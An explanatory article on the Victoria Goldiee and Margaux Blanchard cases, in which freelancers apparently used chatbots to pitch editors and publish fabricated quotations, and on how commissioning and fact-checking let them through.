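# The "Victoria Goldiee" investigation and AI-generated freelance journalism

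## How freelance articles are commissioned, and what AI changed

Since 2022 dozens of freelance articles have appeared under the name "Victoria Goldiee", in outlets such as The Guardian, Business Insider and the design magazine Dwell. In November 2025 Nicholas Hune-Brown, an editor at the nonprofit Toronto online magazine The Local, reported that several of them contained quotations that the people quoted had never given. Four publications took her stories down. On 1 July 2026 Xcaret Nuñez of the Milwaukee public radio station WUWM published *What an investigation into an AI freelancer reveals*, an interview with Hune-Brown from *Lake Effect Special 06/30/26* (Nowakowski, Nuñez and Kokal, 2026), a programme about AI at work. Nuñez added no new evidence about who the writer is, but she reported that editors around the world had since told Hune-Brown that the same writer had pitched them too.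 She also reported that a close friend of hers had accepted a pitch from a freelancer before realising that the writer was probably using AI.

### What the editor takes on trust

Freelance journalists sell articles one at a time, often to editors they have never met. A commission can start with a call for pitches, in which an editor asks for proposals on a theme. In late September 2025, Hune-Brown put out a call for stories about the privatisation of health care. Other outlets keep a form permanently open on their websites. *Your next pitch could be over the phone. Thank AI* (Herrera, 2026) reports that Hanna Raskin, the only full-time employee of a publication about Southern US food, gets three to five pitches a week through such a form, and that nearly 100 freelancers have written for her. Open calls are meant to let strangers pitch, so the editor starts with only what a stranger chooses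 to write. Marina Adami of the Reuters Institute, in an article that Giving Compass reprinted, writes that editors have to assume journalists are who they say they are and are doing the work themselves.

A pitch is usually a few paragraphs in an email that propose a story and serve as a writing sample. According to an essay on pitching for the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, editors judge how the writer will approach the subject as well as the subject itself. The editor therefore trusts that the idea and the prose came from the sender, and that any reporting described as already under way has really begun. The Goldiee pitch named several people she had supposedly interviewed and quoted a Toronto physician, and Hune-Brown says this helped set it apart from the others.

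The editor next looks at the freelancer's clips, which are earlier published articles offered as proof of experience. The editor trusts that the freelancer wrote them and that the publications did some checking. An editor impressed by a clip from a famous publication is relying on that publication's judgement. When Hune-Brown searched for Goldiee's name, he found articles in The Cut, The Guardian and Architectural Digest. The pages and outlets were real, and together they looked like the record of a young freelancer whose career was taking off.

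If the pitch and clips are convincing, the editor takes the idea to a story meeting, and the editor and writer agree on the assignment's length, deadline and fee. The Local's editors agreed to assign Goldiee's story before Hune-Brown looked closely at her work. That order is understandable for a busy editor, since looking into everyone who sends a pitch would take far longer than reading the pitches.

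The writer then reports the story and sends in a draft. The editor normally has only the writer's word that the interviews took place. Editing deals with structure, clarity and gaps in the argument, and all of it can happen by email. It can also make a bad draft look professional. In June 2026 the news section of Science published an article by someone using another journalist's name. *AI in journalism* (Tobitt, 2026), a running list of such cases at the trade title Press Gazette, reports that the real journalist later saw the original draft and called it "dry, clunky and badly written". Several rounds of editing had made the draft publishable.

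Fact-checking is the step that could catch an invented interview. In magazine fact-checking, someone other than the author checks an article's claims and quotations before publication. MIT KSJ, MIT's science journalism programme, describes a checker who compares the text line by line with the source material and sometimes interviews the people in the story again.

Many online outlets do not fully fact-check freelance work. Sharon Bloyd-Peshkin and Susan Currie Sivek interviewed research editors at more than a dozen award-winning magazines for *Magazines find there's little time to fact-check online* (Columbia Journalism Review, about 2017). The magazines fully checked print stories but at most spot-checked online ones. Wired's deputy managing editor told them the magazine lacked the staff to check original online pieces, some of which went live the day they were proposed. In the Review of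 Journalism's *Inconvenient Truths*, a freelance fact-checker says most magazines check only their most important pieces, and often only the ones for print.

The interviews are nearly ten years old, but they covered prize-winning magazines, which were probably more careful than most. They also show that, in place of checking, Wired had people trained as fact-checkers write most of its online stories, while other magazines used a pool of writers they trusted. A newcomer with a good pitch is neither a trained fact-checker nor a trusted writer. In 2025 Wired retracted an online story by a first-time contributor. Tobitt reports in *Wired says ‘AI-written’ story did not have ‘proper fact-check process’* that the magazine admitted skipping both a proper fact-check and a final read by a senior editor.

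The last step is the invoice. To pay a freelancer, a publisher needs a name and an account, and this may be the first time in the process that the writer's claimed identity has to match a record outside the writer's control. Several deceptions were discovered at this stage. Tobitt reports that staff at the Mississippi Free Press suspected nothing until a columnist sent an invoice under a different name. Herrera, who runs a newsletter for freelancers, had received a commissioned draft but not yet published it when the supposed author began pressing for payment to a PayPal account in someone else's name. Wired's editors noticed the payment problem only in the days after they published the story.

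### Why a good pitch stopped being evidence

People deceived editors in all these ways long before AI. Stephen Glass invented people and companies for The New Republic in the 1990s. He forged notes to get past the magazine's fact-checkers and, for one story, set up a fake company website and voicemail. Jayson Blair, a New York Times reporter until 2003, used photographs and other newspapers' reporting to describe places he had not visited. In a conversation that The Local reprinted, Carmine Starnino, editor-in-chief of the Canadian magazine The Walrus, said that men like Glass at least came up with the lies themselves, which was still work.

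A language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, removes most of that work. Developers train the model on an enormous collection of writing until it is good at predicting the next word or piece of a word. To write, the model uses the text so far to compute a probability for each possible next piece, selects one, adds it to the end and repeats. Further training makes the model follow instructions, so it can produce a pitch about private medicine in Canada when asked for one.

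A language model produces text that resembles what a competent person might have written, whether or not it is true. If a user asks for a feature with expert comment and supplies no interviews, the model can invent a plausible quote and attribute it to a real professor. Current chatbots can also search the web, which helps with published facts but cannot supply quotes from an interview that never took place.

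The same ability disrupts the first step of the commission. A specific, well-written pitch used to take hours and a fair amount of skill, so an editor could infer something about its sender. Economists call this a costly signal, an idea that goes back to Michael Spence's work in 1973. The signal is informative because capable people can produce it more easily than others can, so it stops being informative if everyone can produce it with almost no effort.

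Nobody seems to have measured how much tailoring a pitch helps freelancers sell to magazines, but there is good evidence from freelance coding. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where workers apply with a short written proposal and a price, and measured how closely each proposal fitted the job posting. Before language models came into wide use, making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored raised workers' chances of being hired as much as cutting their price by $26 did, in a market where bids ran from $30 to $250. Tailoring was useful to employers because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would finish the job.

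Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and among the workers they hired, a tailored proposal no longer predicted success. For proposals written with the platform's own AI tool, which arrived in April 2023, better tailoring was associated with less effort. Galdin and Silbert also simulated a market in which written proposals carry no information. In that simulation, the most able fifth of workers got hired 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often.

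A coder's proposal is a covering letter for a different kind of work, whereas a journalist's pitch is a small sample of what the editor is buying. The pitch was therefore probably better evidence to begin with, and its loss probably matters more. Hune-Brown's experience is consistent with this. For 15 years he told journalism students that a great pitch could lead to opportunities for an unknown writer, but he told Starnino that there now need not be any link between the pitch and the person.

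Hune-Brown remembers that his previous open call, more than a year before the one Goldiee answered, brought in the usual stream of ideas, some poor but all recognisably human. The 2025 call brought more pitches than he had ever received, and he told Nuñez that the vast majority were clearly AI-generated.

*Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025), another study of Freelancer, found that as cover letters became less informative, employers gave more weight to a worker's past jobs on the platform, which are harder to fake. Overall hiring rates and wages did not measurably change over the six months of the study. These results are more encouraging than the simulation's, and the two papers disagree to some extent about how well a worker's record can replace the cover letter. Galdin and Silbert estimate that everything employers could observe about workers, including their reputation on the platform,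 explained only about 3% of the variation in ability.

A freelance journalist's clips, or previously published articles, are the closest thing editors have to a platform's work record, but they are less reliable. The platform Freelancer records who completed each job, while no one keeps such a record for freelance journalists. If a fabricated article gets past one editor, the writer can show it to the next as a clip.

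### Four problems under one label

Headline writers use "AI freelancer" and "fake journalist" for at least four different situations.

In one type of case, somebody emails editors under an invented persona. Tobitt reports that "Daniel Robson", supposedly a Canadian journalist specialising in extremism and crime, appeared more than two dozen times in Canadian outlets before the editor-in-chief of the Ottawa Citizen concluded that he did not seem to be a real person.

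In an impersonation, by contrast, the journalist is real and is a victim. The June 2026 Science article carried the name of Caroline Williams, an established British freelancer. Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake Caroline* recounts how an impostor used her name and clips, and dealt with editors and interviewees only by email. An editor who looked up those clips would have found nothing wrong with them.

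Real people working under their own names have also submitted articles containing AI fabrications. The Danish newspaper Berlingske suspended a journalist in May 2026 over an article with made-up quotations and experts. The journalist had used an AI tool to summarise expert comments from an earlier Berlingske article, but the tool never received that article and generated false material instead. This looks more like carelessness than fraud. A video call to confirm the author's identity would not have exposed the fabrications.

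The mildest case is undisclosed AI use, where a real author uses AI to help write a piece and does not tell the editor or readers. Ricardo Hausmann, a Harvard professor, used AI to condense a draft for the Financial Times, whose rules forbid it, and the paper added a note saying so. The Wall Street Journal defended a column that the investor Stanley Druckenmiller had written with AI, saying the opinion was his own. Neither dispute was about an invented source or a false name.

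In other cases, the publisher itself is responsible for the fabrication. Global Investigative Journalism Network's *The Rise of AI-Generated 'News' and Fake Journalists* distinguishes outlets that knowingly run fake journalism from those fooled by it. Its main example of the first kind is a company that deceived readers, but not editors, by publishing thousands of articles under more than 50 author personas.

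Victoria Goldiee appears to be a real person, not an AI-generated freelancer. On a call with Hune-Brown, a person discussed the pitch and answered questions for several minutes, then hung up when he raised the quotations. One of the earliest articles under the name dates from May 2022, six months before the release of ChatGPT. At least one later interview, with an actor, was genuine, according to the actor's publicist. Hune-Brown suspected for a while that the name belonged to a content farm, a business that produces articles in bulk under many bylines, but he came to think that one real person was behind it.

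That puts the case closest to a real person who fabricates with AI, with two reservations. First, Hune-Brown never established the writer's real name or where she lives, or even that the voice on the telephone was hers. Second, the use of AI is inferred, mostly from the prose style and the kind of mistakes; The Local wrote only that the quotations were "possibly created using AI". There is stronger evidence that the quotations were false, because Hune-Brown asked the people quoted.

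## How The Local investigated Victoria Goldiee

The Local covers Toronto, and Hune-Brown had posted a call on the social network Bluesky for pitches for an issue about health care and money. In WIRED's *Introducing Kill Switch Podcast* (2026), a rerun of an episode of the podcast Kill Switch, he told the host, Dexter Thomas, that he began checking Goldiee's other articles out of curiosity, with no plan to write about her.

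### From assignment to suspicion

Goldiee's pitch was about "membership medicine", in which Canadian patients pay doctors directly for premium services on top of the public system. She compared these plans to Netflix and Amazon Prime, and proposed to report on what they meant for a health service that prides itself on treating everyone. She claimed to have already interviewed several experts and two ordinary Canadians, a consultant from Vancouver and a construction worker from Hamilton. One of the experts was the Toronto physician Danielle Martin, whom she quoted as calling membership medicine "a creeping form of privatization". She also said she had written for The Globe and Mail, The Walrus and Maisonneuve, Canadian publications that run the same kind of long feature as The Local.

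After the editors agreed to assign the story, Hune-Brown reread the pitch and began to have doubts. Goldiee wrote for The Guardian as someone living in England and for American magazines as an American, so he wondered whether she lived in Toronto, as the story required. He also wondered how she had done about four interviews within a week or two of his call for pitches. He had freelanced for most of his career and knew it was risky to do so much unpaid work when no editor had promised to buy the story. Neither doubt proved much because, as he told Thomas, some writers work across several countries, and a journalism student might reuse interviews from an earlier project.

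Her claims were easy to test, though. Hune-Brown searched for her name together with the names of the three Canadian publications and found nothing. One of his colleagues knew Martin and emailed her, and Martin replied that she had never heard of Goldiee. This was partly luck, because Goldiee had sent a Toronto magazine a quotation from a Toronto doctor. An editor in another city would have had to write to a stranger, and might not have bothered.

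According to The Local, before making any accusation, Hune-Brown emailed Goldiee to ask whether the quotations came from her own interviews and whether she could send some clips, perhaps from The Walrus or Maisonneuve. She replied the next day that she had conducted the interviews herself over the past few weeks. She also said she wrote a regular newsletter for The Walrus and included a link to one called "Lab Insider". Her byline was not on it, and Tracie Jones of The Walrus told Hune-Brown she was certain Goldiee did not write it.

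The prose began to look artificial to him only then. Rereading the pitch, he noticed that Goldiee explained in formulaic sentences why the story mattered, was timely and suited his readers. He concluded that a chatbot had probably written it. He also suspected that he had liked the idea because a language model had reworded his own call for stories where health and money "collide".

By this point Hune-Brown had good evidence of deception, because Martin had denied the interview and The Walrus had denied the job. The writing style was much weaker evidence. Thomas, who also freelances, said he had used the same sort of language in his own pitches, and Hune-Brown agreed that he had no good way to spot AI text.

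### Checking the published articles

If Goldiee had invented an interview for a pitch, she might have done the same in her published articles. Hune-Brown made a spreadsheet of more than two dozen articles under her name and started looking up the people in them. He wrote to those he found to ask whether they had spoken to Goldiee.

This method is simple and fairly strong, because academics and designers usually remember talking to a reporter and can search their email if they don't. It works poorly for members of the public. If an article gives only a first name, an age and a village, failing to find the person is weak evidence that they don't exist. The method is useless for articles with no quotations.

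Hune-Brown began with a feature on the disappearance of small law firms from the Scottish Highlands. The Law Society of Scotland's author page, *Victoria Goldiee*, dates its publication in the Journal of the Law Society of Scotland to 11 September 2025, weeks before Goldiee pitched The Local. Hune-Brown could not find any of the ordinary Scots in the article, and one of the lawyers appeared to be fictitious. Elaine Sutherland, an emeritus professor at the University of Stirling, told him that she had not given the quotation attributed to her, though it was the sort of thing she might say. As far as she could recall, she had never met or spoken to Goldiee. The Scottish government's justice secretary, whom Goldiee had also quoted, did not reply.

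In the Law Society of Scotland's *An important correction and apology to Journal readers*, dated 31 October 2025, the Journal's editor, Joshua King, wrote that on the balance of the evidence the quotations in this article were falsely attributed and probably fabricated. He said this breached Goldiee's contract and the Journal's guidelines, and that he had apologised to the people she had misquoted. No other publisher in the case said as much in public. King had no concerns about the rest of the series, which several other writers had contributed to.

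In October the design magazine Dwell published Goldiee's guide to furnishing the awkward corners of a home. The light piece was full of shopping links, yet it quoted ten leading designers and architects from as far apart as Japan, England and California. Hune-Brown thought an editor should have wondered about that. Dwell has since withdrawn the article, but part of it survives in a blog's repost of *How to Turn Your Home’s Neglected Corners Into Design Gold* (2025).

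The designer Young Huh is quoted there as saying that corners are "like little secrets in a home". She told Hune-Brown that she had not spoken to Goldiee or given the quote. A representative of the architect Barbara Bestor also said that Bestor's side had never talked to Goldiee.

The quotation from the London designer Beata Heuman is more specific. It describes a job for a client in which she upholstered a triangular seat in stripes and put a light on the wall above it. Heuman's representative said she had not heard of Goldiee. If Goldiee or a chatbot made up the quotation, Dwell's readers got a false account of Heuman's work as well as an opinion falsely attributed to her.

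Sally Augustin, whom the article also quoted, did not remember speaking to Goldiee and found no trace of Goldiee in her inbox, but she could not rule it out and was happy for the words to stand. Hune-Brown told Thomas that he had emailed everyone in the article and that they had not spoken to Goldiee. His published account reports only three denials and Augustin's uncertain answer. The three denials are enough to discredit the article, but they do not establish where the other quotations came from.

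The oldest article with disputed quotations is a 2024 piece about climate change memes on the website of the nonprofit Outrider. Goldiee quoted Juliet Pinto as a professor of psychology at Pennsylvania State University. Pinto is a professor of communications there, and she told Hune-Brown that she had not discussed that research with any reporter. Goldiee also quoted Terry Collins, supposedly a climate scientist at the University of California. Hune-Brown could not find such a person, but he found a Terry Collins who runs an institute for green science at Carnegie Mellon University. That Collins said he had never been in contact with Goldiee.

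The wrong job titles make the denials more convincing, because a reporter who had interviewed Pinto would probably have learned what she taught. Language models often make this kind of mistake, as do people who copy details carelessly from a web search.

Goldiee's online portfolio linked to two articles on PS, a lifestyle site formerly called PopSugar. PS had replaced both with a note about its editorial standards before Hune-Brown began his investigation. Nancy Einhart, a former PS editor, recalled that the articles had borrowed far too heavily from work published elsewhere. She had been disappointed because she really liked Goldiee's pitches.

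The copying at PS suggests that Goldiee could have taken real quotes from other journalists' work, so a person's denial that they spoke to her does not prove that she invented their words. Huh and Sutherland denied the quotes as well as the interviews, and Pinto said she had not talked to any reporter about the research. The replies from Heuman, Bestor and Collins show only that she did not interview them, though invention is still the most likely explanation given everything else in those articles.

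Einhart also mentioned that Hune-Brown was the third editor in a couple of months to ask her about Goldiee. The other two had therefore become suspicious at around the time the Journal and Dwell were publishing Goldiee's work, but neither seems to have warned anyone publicly.

Goldiee's first-person essay in The Guardian described discovering underground music in England, from a Somali football league in east London to late-night fried chicken shops. It contained no quotations, so Hune-Brown had no quoted sources to contact. Goldiee told him that she lived in Toronto, but elsewhere she had written as an American, praised the daily specials at a restaurant in Ghana and listed herself as based in Nigeria. She could have lived in more than one of these countries, or drawn on a long visit to London. The contradictions are a good reason to distrust the essay, but they don't show that any particular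 scene in it is false.

### What held up and what nobody could test

Some of the work under Goldiee's name may be honest. The actor Nico Santos's publicist confirmed that she had interviewed him, and the piece ran in Vogue Philippines. Thomas also looked at three of her articles for Business Insider, two from just before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and one from just after. Each was an interview with one person who, as far as he could tell, exists. He found the articles rather boring but apparently legitimate. He had not asked those people whether they had spoken to her, so this check was weaker than the one on the Santos interview.

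Tobitt reports that Business Insider removed 38 first-person essays in 2025 after discovering that a contributor had misrepresented their identity. But Goldiee's three articles were still online when Thomas recorded his episode.

Other articles were impossible to check. Goldiee wrote in Architectural Digest that people were redesigning their rooms to look like Korean television drama sets, and she quoted a Korean production designer who is very hard to reach. Hune-Brown could not say whether that interview had happened, and the magazine did not answer his questions. In October 2025, dozens of small American newspapers ran her list of slang from Black Twitter, which explained that "brazy" is "crazy" with a different first letter. The list reads like filler, which a person could have written without a chatbot.

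Other articles and author pages do not appear in Hune-Brown's account. Passionfruit's *Victoria Goldiee*, an author page at a site that covers online creators, lists her February 2023 profile of the fashion influencer Aliyah Bah. Her biography there also lists Business Insider and the British newspaper Metro among her publishers. Kiplinger's *Victoria Goldiee*, a page at the personal finance publisher, adds Architectural Digest and The Telegraph to the list. Nobody seems to have published a check of these claims. Some may well be true, as the Architectural Digest byline was.

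Of the two dozen or more articles in his spreadsheet, Hune-Brown published direct evidence of false quotations or interviews in three, from the Journal, Dwell and Outrider. An editor said that two more contained plagiarism. This evidence shows that Goldiee deceived several publications, but we can't reliably estimate from it how much of her output was false, especially because he probably looked hardest at the articles that seemed most suspicious.

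### The telephone call

Two weeks after the pitch arrived, Hune-Brown asked Goldiee for a call to discuss her story. Editors often do this before they confirm an assignment with a new writer, so the request did not reveal any suspicion. They agreed on a video call, but ten minutes before it started she emailed to say she would join by phone, so he never saw her face. The cheerful voice on the line sounded to him like a young woman with an African accent.

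He asked where in Toronto she lived, and she said "Bloor", one of the city's busiest shopping streets. He compared this to a New Yorker answering "Broadway". When he asked about the story, she described it in almost the same words as the pitch, as if she had the text in front of her.

He then told Goldiee that Martin did not remember speaking to her. She replied that her personal assistant had conducted the interview, although she had said in her email that she did the interviews herself. Very few freelance journalists can afford an assistant.

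She had a quick answer to everything else too. She said she had moved to Canada that year, which would explain her British articles. She said PS had deleted her work because the editor who published it had left. Einhart had left PS, but remembered that PS removed the work because of the copying.

Hune-Brown has given two accounts of Goldiee's explanation for why he could not find her Canadian stories. In his article, she says most of them were in print, but on the podcast he recalled her saying most were online only. The discrepancy matters little, because editors at The Globe and Mail, The Walrus and Maisonneuve all told him they did not believe she had ever written for them.

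After about five minutes he brought up the Scottish article. He said he had emailed the professor she quoted, and that the professor had never spoken to her. There was a silence, and he realised Goldiee had hung up. She has not answered his emails since.

Hanging up is weak evidence of guilt. Hune-Brown himself described the call as a nightmare for the person at the other end, who had expected to talk about an assignment and was instead questioned about her career. The changes to her online accounts over the next few days are more telling. Her portfolio vanished, her page on Muck Rack, a site that lists journalists' published work, became private, and an X account that had shared her articles disappeared. These changes link the person on the phone to the byline better than anything she said during the call, because she must either have controlled those accounts or have been in touch with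 someone who did.

### The editors who came forward

Hune-Brown was also writing to the publications, and Outrider, The Guardian, Dwell and the Journal each removed an article. The Guardian's first notice said that the essay was under review, and a later one cited editorial standards. Hune-Brown told Nuñez that The Guardian had apologised, but the wording Tobitt quotes contains no apology.

The investigation appeared in November 2025, and editors in several countries wrote to Hune-Brown within days. The Local described some of their messages in a follow-up. The editor of a small Indigenous-led newsroom on the West Coast had assigned Goldiee a story earlier that week, and Hune-Brown told Thomas that the editor and Goldiee were very close to signing a contract. An editor in the United States was already working on the second draft of a story about people living on public land in the American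 Southwest, supposedly based on Goldiee's own years of living in a van. The editor searched for Goldiee's name one more time and found Hune-Brown's article.

Both editors avoided being deceived because they looked Goldiee up after The Local had published its investigation. A few weeks earlier, the same search would have led them to her work in The Guardian and Dwell, which would probably have reassured them, as it had at first reassured Hune-Brown.

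Other editors had received pitches but had not commissioned anything. They worked for a local paper in Tulsa, a new books publication in Oakland, specialist titles on military service and Grand Prix racing, the Financial Times and the scientific journal Nature. Goldiee had also pitched The Globe and Mail, one of the newspapers she claimed to have written for.

Hune-Brown told Nuñez that no other story of his had drawn such a reaction from journalists. Some newsrooms have circulated it as a warning, and journalism ethics courses have used it. He says he has heard from dozens of editors, though nobody has published a count of the pitches. The number of editors who received one is probably higher, because those who ignored the email, or published the article and never noticed a problem, had little reason to write to him.

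### Who she is, and whether a chatbot wrote the articles

Goldiee does not seem to have given her own account. Hune-Brown retold the story in a March podcast episode, Question Everything's *The Talented Ms. Goldiee* (2026). "Victoria Goldiee" is listed as one of its two guests, but that may only refer to her part in the story. Hune-Brown told Thomas that he had not heard from her since the call, and in the summer he still referred to her as "whoever this person was" when speaking to Nuñez.

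He thinks she is one person, although not necessarily one called Victoria Goldiee, mainly because the same interests, such as Korean dramas and Afrobeats, recur over several years of articles. The early writing also sounded personal to him. In May 2022 the website Black Ballad published her essay about toxic positivity on social media, in which she described the pressure to be productive and said that most people like her were tired. The grammar was shaky, but he thought the feeling was sincere. This is a reasonable reading of the evidence, but it would be hard to rule out that someone else took over the name later or that several people shared it.

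Her location is also an inference. Hune-Brown believes that she comes from Nigeria or still lives there, based on her writing and on social media posts that have since disappeared. He is therefore relying on what Goldiee wrote about herself, after showing how unreliable she was. The Nigerian details may deserve more trust than the others, though, because they did not help her pass as a Toronto reporter or an American living in a van.

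After the story came out, a social scientist told him about a similar problem with paid research interviews. Participants kept their cameras off and gave generic answers after long pauses, and many seemed to be in Nigeria, based on their internet addresses. This account may be useful to other researchers, but it isn't evidence of where Goldiee lives.

People have often sounded more certain about the use of AI than the evidence allows. The producers of kill switch billed their episode as the story of how Hune-Brown uncovered "an AI journalist". Starnino (2025) wrote in *The Phantom Writer Who Fooled the Internet* that the articles had "all the watermarks of chatbot prose". Hune-Brown was more careful in his follow-up for The Local, but in conversation with Starnino he described the Guardian essay, the removed article he had been able to check least, as "a good ChatGPT piece".

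Nobody has produced a chat log, a draft with a leftover prompt or an admission. None of the four publications that removed articles after his enquiries said publicly that a chatbot had written them. King came closest, remarking that "rapidly evolving technology" might demand more rigour from journalists and lawyers.

The evidence that Goldiee used AI is circumstantial but fairly good. Her articles included ordinary people whom nobody could trace and real experts whose details were slightly wrong but whose comments were plausible and on exactly the right subject. A chatbot with no interviews to work from would be likely to produce this mix. Her prose also became much smoother after 2022, though three years of practice and some good editors could account for part of that improvement.

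The range of Goldiee's pitches is harder to explain without AI than their number. Hune-Brown told Thomas that the scale would have been impossible without AI, which is a little too strong, since a determined person can send a great many emails. But editors in unrelated fields told Hune-Brown that her ideas fitted their publications pretty well. To write those pitches herself, she would have had to learn what editors wanted at publications about motor racing and military life, and at a scientific journal. A chatbot could have done most of that work in a few minutes.

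Goldiee wrote to Hune-Brown that she had conducted the interviews herself. Even if she used a chatbot at every stage, that would not excuse the claim. A careless writer might publish a chatbot's invented quotation in good faith, but Goldiee would have known whether she had ever spoken to Danielle Martin.

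## Pitches written to fit the editor: the Margaux Blanchard case

Goldiee was not the first freelancer of this kind to get into well-known publications. In August 2025, three months before The Local published its investigation, Tobitt (2025) reported in *Wired and Business Insider remove 'AI-written' freelance articles* that six British and American publications had run work by a "Margaux Blanchard". Most of the articles featured named people whose details Tobitt could not verify, and Blanchard appears to be an invented persona. Several editors have described their emails with her in enough detail to trace fairly closely how her pitches came to suit the people who received them.

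### How a pitch comes to match the magazine

If someone pastes an editor's call for pitches into a language model and asks for a proposal, the call is the model's best guide to a good answer. The model turns the editor's themes, and sometimes the editor's phrases, into a story idea. If the user adds a few of the magazine's past articles, the model can also draw on the magazine's tone and usual subjects, producing a pitch that seems to come from a devoted reader.

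In City AM's *Mass hallucinations*, an editor at the London business newspaper's magazine describes giving ChatGPT the last few issues and asking for feature ideas. It immediately suggested two that were worryingly close to stories the editor was already thinking of writing. This was one informal trial, but the editor had not published those ideas anywhere, so ChatGPT must have based them on the kinds of stories the magazine usually runs.

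The editor had recently received a pitch from a "Joseph Wales", who turned out to be a man in Nairobi. He later said that he paid for a service that alerted him to calls for pitches, and that he had used the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek to answer this one. The call, posted on X, had asked for ideas that were "big, bold, fun, weird". The pitch fit all four words, offering an invented account of six weeks undercover in a war between London's fried chicken shops, with corporate spies, planted flies and a manager's warning written on a napkin.

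The online labour marketplace Freelancer built the same method into its site. *Signaling in the Age of AI* describes how the site's AI tool generated a cover letter from the employer's job description, which the worker could then edit or send as it was. The study found that AI made letters fit the jobs substantially better, but found only suggestive evidence that it also won workers more replies.

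When a pitch closely fits a publication, an editor can come to believe things the pitch never states. Jimmy Thomson, editor-in-chief of Canada's National Observer, posted a call for pitches on Bluesky and received an unusually large number of replies. *Who's Sending AI Scam Story Pitches to Newsrooms?* (Krichel, 2026) describes one that proposed a feature on how short-term rentals were straining rural Indigenous territories and named places from Haida Gwaii to Prince Edward County. Thomson felt that the writer "really knew our publication", assumed from the details that the writer lived in Canada, and assigned the story.

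The draft had no characters, no news hook and only unnamed sources. Thomson ran it through five AI detectors, programs that estimate whether a language model wrote a text, and they marked most of it as probably AI-generated. He dropped the story, but told Krichel that he could well have published it. The chatbot could get a subject from the call and place names from its training, but nobody had done any reporting, which became obvious only in the full draft.

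### Gravemont

A pitch can also improve after the editor replies. The editor's questions show the sender what is missing, and the sender can paste them into the chatbot along with the earlier emails. Blanchard's emails to Jacob Furedi read as if somebody was doing this, although nobody has seen a chat log.

Furedi had set up Dispatch earlier in 2025 to publish long reporting from real places. At the start of August, Tobitt reports, Blanchard offered Furedi a story about Gravemont, a disused mining town in rural Colorado that had become a secretive training ground for death investigators. She proposed to write about the scientists, former police officers and former miners who handled the bodies there, the trade in donated remains and the emotional toll of the work. She said she had reported on hidden training sites before and had contacts in forensic circles. City AM quotes a passage in which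 corpses arrive at night for use in mock apartments and bus stations.

Furedi immediately thought the pitch sounded like ChatGPT, but also that it would otherwise have been the "perfect Dispatch pitch". An editor who judged it only by its plausibility could reasonably have accepted it, because similar places exist. Playas, a former copper company town in New Mexico, is a training centre for emergency workers, and Colorado Mesa University keeps donated bodies outdoors for forensic research.

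He usually ignores pitches that he thinks a chatbot wrote. This time he replied that he could find nothing about Gravemont online and asked how she had heard of it.

Blanchard answered that she was not surprised, because Gravemont "doesn't advertise itself". She said a retired forensic pathologist had mentioned it in an interview for another article, and she had since pieced the story together from public records requests, conversations with former trainees and hints in conference materials. None of these sources named the town in print, she wrote, but a former miner had confirmed what it had become. She added that the town's obscurity was why the story would appeal to Dispatch's readers.

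Furedi pointed out the best evidence against the story, and Blanchard presented that evidence as a reason to buy it. Such a claim is hard for an editor to judge because good investigative reporters do find things that nobody has written about. But an honest reporter at that stage would normally have something to show, such as a name, a document or a location on a map, whereas Blanchard's answer explained why each of these was missing.

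Furedi could test one claim in the pitch, because a public records request leaves paperwork even if the agency refuses it. He asked to see Blanchard's requests, and also asked what she charged and how long she would need in Gravemont, a town that does not exist. She asked for five to seven days there and a fee of $670, or £500, but ignored the question about the records. On 15 August he accused her by email of publishing fabricated stories. She had not answered when Tobitt's article appeared six days later.

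A section editor at a well-known magazine, who asked to remain anonymous, told Tobitt about another pitch from Blanchard that suited the magazine but was very general. The editor asked for a reporting plan and a list of sources. Blanchard's replies were hardly more specific and repeated words and phrases from the editor's own message.

The editor turned the story down and explained what the magazine would have wanted, using a made-up person as an example. Blanchard replied that she now understood and attached a reporting plan. In it, she promised to speak to the made-up person and to several other people. A quick search showed that they did not exist either.

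This mistake is probably the best evidence that a chatbot was writing Blanchard's replies. A careless human liar might have made it too, but it would be odd for someone who had read the email. It is much easier to explain if somebody gave the email to a chatbot and asked for a reporting plan, since a model that has to name a source will readily use one already in the conversation.

Blanchard's pitches did not always appeal to the editor. In July she offered City AM's magazine 1,200 words on silent dance parties as fitness classes, in "that slightly cheeky City AM voice". The editor thought it was a terrible pitch and forgot about it until the scandal broke. Failures like this matter little to a sender who can produce a new pitch in minutes.

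### The wedding story at Wired

The most successful pitch was about weddings held in Minecraft, Roblox and other online spaces. Wired's management later wrote, in a post that Tobitt quotes, that nobody could have designed a better Wired pitch and that it had everything the magazine looks for: a quirky internet subculture, good pictures and a larger point about love and community.

Nothing during editing made the editor suspicious. Blanchard answered notes promptly and pleasantly, as editors hope a new writer will. Quick replies are also easy for someone who has done no interviews, because a chatbot can fill any gap immediately, while a real reporter who needs one more detail may have to wait days for a source to call back.

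Wired published the article in May 2025. Mashable called it a "charming feature" in its own follow-up, and Fast Company picked it up too. Within days, Blanchard failed to give Wired enough information to enter her in its payment system and insisted on PayPal or a cheque. A suspicious editor ran the text through two AI detectors, and both classified it as likely human-written. The editor then examined the story's details more closely and wrote to Blanchard again, and the head of the research desk made further checks. Wired concluded that the entire article was an AI fabrication and withdrew it about two weeks after publication.

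The checks that Wired admitted skipping would have had a good chance of catching it. One interviewee was Jessica Hu, a 34-year-old wedding officiant from Chicago who had supposedly made her name as a "digital celebrant" on Twitch, Discord and VRChat. Someone well known for conducting weddings online should be easy to find there, but Tobitt could find no such officiant.

The same sort of problem ran through the other articles that Tobitt examined:

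| Publication | Subject | What looked wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SFGate | Disneyland "superfans" | A content creator with more than 100,000 followers whom Tobitt could not find |
| Business Insider | Two personal essays, on working from home and on having a first child at 45 | The author had misrepresented their identity, as the editor-in-chief later told staff |
| Index on Censorship | The difficulties of journalists in Guatemala | Named experts with no online profiles |
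| Naked Politics | Young people waiting for mental health care | Named experts with no online profiles |
| Cone Magazine | Streetwear brands and printed zines | A label's co-founder and a brand's creative director who left no trace |

Blanchard's biography also changed to suit the publication. Index on Censorship, which campaigns for freedom of expression, introduced her as a freelancer covering human rights, though none of her other known articles were about that. The publications are so different that a regular reader of one would probably not have read the others and seen the same writer presented as a human rights reporter, a Disneyland enthusiast and a new mother.

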